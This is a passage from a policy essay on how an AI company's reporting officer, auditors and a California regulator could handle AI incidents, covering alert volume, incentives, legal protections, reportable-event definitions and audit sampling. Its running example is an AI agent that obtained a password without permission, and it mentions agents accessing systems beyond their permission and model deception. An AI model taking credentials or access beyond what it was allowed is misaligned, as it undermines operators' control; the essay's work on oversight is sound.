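In the autumn the regulator picks 20 of the company's 80 unreported cases, including the one from January. The auditor agrees that the January case fell below the threshold, because the agent never tried to use the password. The officer faces no penalty, but the auditor criticises them for accepting the team's word that it had solved the problem. The company would have fixed the fault two months earlier if the officer had asked about copies.

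### Would the officer drown in reports?

If the internal threshold for reporting is low, staff may report every odd thing an agent does. An officer with a few assistants can probably handle the reports that people send, but automated monitors could send too many. If they raise 2,000 alerts a week, nobody can properly examine each one by the end of the next working day.

The monitoring team would have to review the alerts first and send the officer those it couldn't explain. This brings back some of the risk that the low threshold was meant to remove, because a tired reviewer can explain away a real incident. The auditor should therefore also check some alerts that never reached the officer, which would help find incidents that can't appear in a sample of the officer's closed cases.

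### Whose side is the officer on?

The company chooses the officer, pays them and can sack them. Even an officer with full authority may give way, as Haider did at MoneyGram. A law could require the company to tell the regulator promptly whenever an officer leaves, and let the officer explain why to the regulator in private. The company could still get rid of a difficult officer, but doing so would be awkward.

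Audits would also give the officer more reason to report. In the earlier example, the expected loss from silence was $50,000, so the officer kept quiet if reporting brought a 20% chance of losing a $400,000 job, an expected loss of $80,000. If auditors also examine a quarter of unreported cases, the chance of discovery rises from 10% to about 32.5%, and the expected loss from silence rises to about $162,500. The officer would then report even with a 40% chance of losing the job, an expected loss of $160,000.

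The company's calculation would change much less. It saved money by staying silent unless the chance of discovery was above about 91%, which is a good reason to leave the decision to the officer.

None of this helps if the officer sincerely agrees with the managers. Someone who has spent years at a company and thinks its models are safe may find an innocent explanation for most of what they see. In his order, Newsom asked about another approach, having independent verification organisations onsite at large developers to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. A company could have both an officer and outside auditors, since outsiders should be less likely to adopt the company's view but staff may be slower to confide in them.

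### Do written reasons make people less candid?

An officer who has to explain every decision may soon paste the same sentence into each file. A stock phrase like "No material risk identified" would satisfy a careless regulator without giving an auditor any useful information. The law could instead require the officer to state the specific fact that put the case below the threshold, such as that the agent never tried the password. An auditor can easily check a statement like that against the logs.

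Fear of lawsuits is harder to address. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. An officer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the January note might write less in it, or discuss the case by phone.

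It would probably be best to keep the officer's notes out of private lawsuits but leave the logs and other underlying records available, much as American law does with SARs. The protection would have to last even if a later incident hurt somebody, because the officer can't predict that when writing the notes. An injured person would lose the most candid account of what the company knew, but without the protection the officer might never have written it.

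IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends protecting companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. A bond could suit near misses that companies have no legal duty to report, though somebody would have to judge good faith.

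### Can a law define what to report?

American cybersecurity law is a discouraging precedent for defining a reportable incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the term still had no settled definition four years later. Companies also exploit loose wording. Wei and Heim write that when American safety regulators asked carmakers for documents about defects, the carmakers denied that the defects existed or had anything to do with safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the problem it had denied.

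Exceptions to a reporting duty also cause problems. Some states exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

The illustrative law tries to avoid such arguments by making the duty to report depend mostly on facts. A company can usually tell from its logs whether an agent used a password without permission, but not whether the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as SB 53 requires for deception by a model. A fixed list of reportable events will miss new kinds of failure, so the regulator would need the power to add to it, perhaps once a year.

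The list could also cover too many minor incidents. An agent might open the wrong folder on the company's own network 50 times a day, and each time would count as using a system without permission. The regulator could let the officer report minor internal cases as a monthly total. A sudden rise would still be visible, and nobody would have to write a separate report for each case.

### What can an audit find?

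A regulator who reviews a sample of 20 of the 80 unreported cases will probably catch an officer who habitually hides cases, but will probably miss one who hides a single case. If four of the 80 should have been reported to the state, the sample has about a 69% chance of including at least one of them. If only one should have been, the chance is 25%. Doubling the sample to 40 raises these chances to 94% and 50%. The regulator could improve the odds with less extra work by always including cases in which the person who made the internal report disagreed with the officer.

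At two days a case, 20 cases would take 40 days, so one auditor could cover five companies a year. California may soon have organisations able to do this work. Newsom's order gives the state until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI models for safety risks under a law he signed in September. The regulator should choose the auditor as well as the cases, even if the company pays, because an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract could be captured as easily as the officer.

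The regulator also needs the power to act on what the auditor finds. Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. The emergency shutdown power in the November recommendations would be too drastic for a file of old passwords. A power to order a specific repair by a set date would be more useful in most cases, and harder for a company to call excessive.
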